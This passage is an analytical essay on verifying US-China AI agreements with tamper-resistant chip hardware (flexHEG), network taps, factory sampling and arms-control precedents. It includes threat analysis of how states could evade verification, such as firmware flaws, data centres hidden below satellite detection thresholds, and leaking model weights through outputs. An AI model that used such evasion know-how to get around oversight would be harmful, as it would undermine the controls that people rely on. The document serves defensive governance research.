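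Persuading states to join may be harder than persuading them to stay, because one of them may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join, given plausible values. At the values in their main example, however, it would not, because racing would be worth $1.5\times0.9\times0.8=1.08$ to the leader, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. It would join only if it put $P(\text{doom})$ above about 0.17, or if its rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08. A modest concession might be enough. But if $U(W)$ is 2, racing is worth 1.44, and the rival would have to raise the agreement's value by more than 44 per cent.

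### How far to trust the model

The model puts the value of losing to a rival at 0, the same as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. They do not calculate how much it matters, but the inequality is easy to extend. If losing is worth $L$, cheating does not pay when

$$(1-P(\text{doom}))\,\bigl[U(W)\,P(W\mid D)+L\,(1-P(W\mid D))\bigr]<1.$$

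With $L=0.3$, chosen only for illustration, the first threshold falls from 0.74 to about 0.68. If $U(W)$ is 2, the threshold falls from 0.56 to 0.48, and a state would gain by racing even without a head start. Aarne and Petrie expect their basic conclusions to hold in a more realistic model. That seems right for a state that is fairly content with the status quo, but not for one that badly wants to dominate.

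One of their formulas also appears to be wrong. They give $P(\text{doom})>1/U(W)$ as the condition under which cheating never pays, however likely the cheater is to win. Setting $P(W\mid D)$ to 1 in their own inequality gives

$$P(\text{doom})>1-\frac{1}{U(W)}.$$

The two conditions agree only when $U(W)$ is 2. When it is 1.5, the risk has to exceed 0.33, and the printed threshold of 0.67 is too pessimistic. When it is 4, the risk has to exceed 0.75, and the printed threshold of 0.25 is much too optimistic. The error does not affect the thresholds of 0.74 and 0.56.

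Even the corrected condition does not guarantee compliance. A state that was sure of winning could give up part of its lead to proceed more carefully, which would reduce $P(\text{doom})$ and make cheating attractive again. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this, and that the model treats cheating as all or nothing. Real violations would range from refusing an inspection to training a banned model in a secret data centre. An agreement might survive a small violation if the offender accepted more intrusive inspections for a while, but finding one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there were others.

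Each government also acts on its own beliefs, so an agreement that would benefit both sides can still fail because the leading state is overconfident about winning the AI race or unworried about catastrophe.

### Which agreement would last longer

Aarne and Petrie conclude that rules enforced by chips are less durable than promises that states can break at will, because durability in their model depends on the cheater's head start. Under a verification-based agreement, the other side can drop its own restrictions as soon as it detects cheating, which keeps $P(W\mid D)$ near 0.5. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a state may secretly learn to disable the rules on its own chips while they still bind its rival, which then needs time to find its own way around them. A flaw in the firmware might let the cheater disable the rules on a huge number of chips at once. If the cheater is an approver,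 it can also veto any change to the rules that would help its rival catch up.

Verification has a weakness that Aarne and Petrie call compute overhang. Every state keeps large numbers of chips that could run forbidden work. If the agreement collapses, all of them can switch to that work immediately, and the resulting race may be faster and more dangerous than if there had been no agreement. In the model, this raises $P(\text{doom})$ and so makes cheating less attractive. As with nuclear deterrence, the agreement is less likely to fail because failure would be so bad, but this deterrent does little to prevent a failure caused by an accident or a false alarm.

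Rulesets would have the advantage if even a brief violation could be decisive. With nearly real-time verification, a cheater might have only hours before the others responded. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find it plausible that hours would be enough, but that judgement becomes less certain as AI speeds up AI research.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun human control. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement did not call for an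 immediate slowdown or endorse flexHEG or any other device. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published by Amodo, connects the request to verification between the two countries, such as proof that a set of chips is only running models and not training them. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools, so it has a commercial interest in their use.

The two governments have not gone as far. In September, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks.

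Both governments confirmed that the U.S.-China summit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents (for the Chinese account, see Xinhua, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026). It remained unclear which incidents would count or what each side would report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

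Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new commitment will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

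Neither the published September terms on AI nor Bessent's account of the November understanding includes any verification. The incident channel depends on each government to report its own problems. The military commitment would be especially hard to check with a flexHEG, because an inspector cannot tell from a chip's computations whether a person approved an attack. The two governments have not announced a limit on training or computing capacity, which flexHEGs would be better suited to verify.

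A more ambitious agreement would also need officials who could run it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the September summit, argues that neither government has an institution with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. In the United States, most of the expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under voluntary arrangements and cannot stop a release. China has no evaluator with clear authority. Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one or two years and to lead to technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, not a single arms-control treaty. A ruleset-based agreement with updates every three months would require each government to have an office that could judge each new set of rules and sign or reject it.

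## Making the device trustworthy, and what arms control teaches

A flexHEG is useful between rivals only if each side believes the statements signed by the other's devices. Aarne and Petrie think this trust will eventually require an international body to choose a standard design, oversee the factories, keep registries of chips and data centres, and decide which chips count as relevant to AI. They expect the process to begin with an interim standard that uses existing technology.

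Arms control offers several models for such a body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on about 100 international civil servants. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under their missile treaties, without an agency. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University (2026) expects a multilateral AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing models. For an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone, mutual inspection looks simpler, because neither government would have to trust an agency's staff.

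### A design both sides can accept

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or remote off-switches. The H20 had no flexHEG, and an American flexHEG would probably attract more suspicion, since its stated purpose is to monitor the chip and perhaps to stop it.

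The quickest way to get a common design is to review an existing one. But manufacturers build commercial security features for lower-stakes uses, under pressure to release the next chip, and often tie them to proprietary systems that competitors cannot copy. Open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid some of these problems. Reviewers could still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards.

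Designing the device together would make this harder, because engineers would have to justify each choice to the other side. Aarne and Petrie think an existing design may be good enough for the firmware and the guarantee processor's logic, which experts can check after they have been designed. The enclosure is most likely to need a new joint design, because its security is much harder to prove.

Rivals who cannot work together could duplicate parts instead. Each bloc would supply its own guarantee processor, all data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too, so third countries could also trust the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that raising the overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost would be tolerable. But both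 sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs. One solution is to put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Measuring a warhead's radiation can confirm that it is real, but also reveals secrets of its design. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a solution in the Trilateral Initiative. An instrument would measure the object behind an "information barrier" and show only a red or green light, indicating, for example, whether the object contained more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The host had to be sure that the instrument leaked nothing else, and the inspector had to be sure that the host had not rigged the light. From 2007 Britain and Norway developed an information barrier together, so that states with and without nuclear weapons could both trust it. No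 treaty has yet put either system into use.

A flexHEG is an information barrier for computation, but its job is harder than that of a warhead instrument, which makes a few fixed measurements during a supervised visit. A flexHEG has to run changing firmware for years in a building that belongs to the inspected party. Under the START I missile treaty, the host could examine the inspectors' equipment beforehand, and the inspectors could test it against a known standard to check for sabotage. With a flexHEG, inspectors would have to repeat such checks throughout the device's life.

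### Watching the factory

A trustworthy design gives no protection if the factory builds something else. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of malicious hidden circuits mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie therefore want cameras and a resident overseer from each major bloc in every facility that helps to make flexHEGs. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Inspectors would also take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000, trigger their self-disabling mechanisms and compare detailed images of the chips with the approved design.

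If a cheater slips $n$ compromised devices into production and inspectors sample a fraction $p$ of all devices, the chance that they pick at least one compromised device is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If inspectors test 1 in 1,000 devices ($p=0.001$), they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices but only a 9.5 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching the smaller batch, they would have to test about 3 per cent of all devices, or 1 in 34.

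How much the missed batches matter depends on the agreement. If each device can do $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, 1,000 of them running at full speed would take almost four months to reach a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP, and 100 would take more than three years. Sampling therefore protects a training cap fairly well, but it is poor protection for the weights of a shared model, since a thief may need only one compromised device.

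Aarne and Petrie also propose giving each customer a random selection of devices. A state that buys a tenth of production would then receive, on average, a tenth of any compromised batch. To obtain 1,000 compromised devices, it would have to get 10,000 past the inspectors, and the chance that the inspectors sample none of them is about 1 in 22,000.

These figures assume that the tests detect any compromised device they examine. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled chips. If inspectors image one in ten of them, and only imaging would reveal the flaw, their chance of detecting the batch of 1,000 falls from 63 to 9.5 per cent. Comparing chips with the approved design would not reveal a flaw in the design itself.

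The closest precedent is the factory monitoring under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. About 30 monitors lived beside a missile plant on the other side's territory and checked whatever left it (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Those at the Soviet plant at Votkinsk had an industrial X-ray machine, according to *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (Glaser, 2024). The two countries conducted about 850 on-site inspections under the treaty.

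The missile monitors could stay outside the plant because they could recognise a banned missile at the gate by its size or with an X-ray. A compromised chip may look and behave exactly like a sound one, so overseers have to be inside the factory, close to the manufacturer's trade secrets. Location may also be a problem, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and equal access for both blocs could mean admitting Chinese officials to factories in Taiwan.

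### Finding what nobody declared

The IAEA's original inspection system concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, which led to the agency's worst failures. Iraq, for example, came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments responded with agreements called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit almost any location in a country. Baker found no known major failures of the strengthened system, or of the strongest US-Russian and test-ban systems. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and the number of undetected violations is unknown.

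For AI, Aarne and Petrie propose registering flexHEG devices, other powerful AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking equipment, and inspecting a random selection of each. Devices could log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction.

False declarations can also help inspectors, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria told the IAEA it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA later concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor. Declarations still need outside checks, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes this point about the reports governments now require from AI developers.

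Chips that already exist are the largest gap. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, after which owners could return some chips to have flexHEG fitted. They expect good coverage because a few large companies own most of the chips. The figures in *How to Catch a GPU* partly support this. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

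Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 100 such chips fits in a 12-metre container and looks ordinary from above. A state that actively hides a site might be able to conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

Running at a full speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each, 10,000 chips would reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in less than 12 days but would need more than three years to reach $10^{27}$. Inspectors would therefore have a reasonable chance of finding the site before it broke a cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP, but little chance with a cap of $10^{25}$. Unfortunately, algorithmic progress pushes states towards lower caps.

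National intelligence agencies would have to do much of the searching. They could watch for unexplained construction, front companies, or AI researchers who suddenly change their routines. Intelligence agencies have long given the IAEA tips about secret nuclear sites, but only voluntarily and inconsistently, and other states may suspect the evidence is fake. Inspectors can settle the matter if they have the right to inspect the site. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, but chips leave no comparable residue when moved.

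The proposed exemption for consumer graphics cards leaves another gap, because the best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips. Recalling cards already sold would be impractical, but manufacturers could limit the usefulness of new cards in large clusters. The exemption depends on keeping the weights of powerful models away from small groups that own such cards, and on home computers remaining unsuitable for frontier training. Aarne and Petrie think home computers are unlikely ever to become suitable, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

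### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Baker argues that, with preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than tasks already accomplished in nuclear arms control. Almost every state told inspectors where its nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no higher than what states accepted for nuclear non-proliferation. The strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The two superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones, which mattered more to them. An early agreement on AI could likewise cover only a few data centres, provided its rules made it easy to add more.

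The necessary preparation includes developing a secure, private and affordable way to check chips once inspectors have access to them. FlexHEG is meant to solve this problem, so Baker's argument is a good reason to develop it, but not evidence that it will work.

The nuclear analogy is weakest for materials. Uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and give off radiation, and obtaining them in weapons-usable form is the hardest part of making a bomb. AI chips are commercial products that companies buy in the millions, and the same chip can switch between harmless and forbidden work from one hour to the next.

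Late detection is also less useful with AI. Inspectors who find illicit plutonium can still lock it up, but by the time they find a forbidden model, its owner may have copied the weights elsewhere, and nobody can recall a model after its public release. The rules will also change much faster. A missile treaty can count the same kinds of missile for decades, but an AI agreement would need new thresholds as algorithms improved. Each firmware update could also introduce a flaw that the original inspection could not have found.

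### Doing without a jointly trusted chip

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines threats to chips from design through production and finds that no single countermeasure gives sufficient protection. It recommends that neutral authorities carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct because an update cannot remove a malicious circuit from a finished chip.

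*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) tries to avoid the problem by monitoring the whole data centre from its edge. Network taps on every cable to the outside world would compute hashes of the data going in and out and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier could later pick some hashes at random, and the prover would have to supply the original data to a secure facility. The facility would repeat the computations and check that they matched the prover's account, without showing the data to the verifier.

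Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of the light signal, so both can check the taps. The prover can confirm that only hashes are leaving, and the verifier can confirm that the prover has not altered them. When the system needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The two sides therefore do not have to trust the same processor.

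The verifier needs to check only a small part of the traffic. If the prover has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. If only 0.01 per cent are false, the same number of checks has a 27 per cent chance. The same formula applies to sampling devices at the factory.

Cankaya and colleagues have not tested the complete system on real hardware. They assume that someone is physically monitoring the site to rule out other connections, and they leave undeclared data centres to other methods. Some information could also leak through AI models' answers to users. In their worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the models' outputs exactly reproducible should greatly reduce this leak, because checkers could then treat any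 deviation as suspicious.

Another limitation is that the taps prevent the secret export of results but do not directly prevent the forbidden computation that produces them inside the data centre. This is serious if the forbidden work is automated AI research, because the research systems could use the results there. Cankaya and colleagues are therefore also working on taps for the traffic between chips.

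A jointly trusted chip may therefore be unnecessary for verifying what a declared data centre has done. Taps could also go into existing data centres, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. But taps alone would not stop an owner from opening a server and copying another country's model, so controlled deployment on a rival's territory still needs something like flexHEG's enclosure.

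States could combine several verification methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to identify six largely independent approaches. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, network taps (in which the paper includes flexHEG), and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The approaches that rely on people could start soonest, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect the technical approaches to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress.

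*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly rates flexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning that the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Physical inspection is the only verification method it rates as ready. The survey also argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof against a state as long as tampering leaves evidence, because even a state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. This standard is sensible for limits on large training runs, but not for controlled deployment.

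Engineers have begun testing some of the alternatives. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat this equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both projects use existing Nvidia chips and are tiny compared with a frontier data centre.

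Chinese and Western researchers are also working on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They find that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and they call for more testing involving public authorities and industry. They also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust, which a jointly designed enclosure would depend on.
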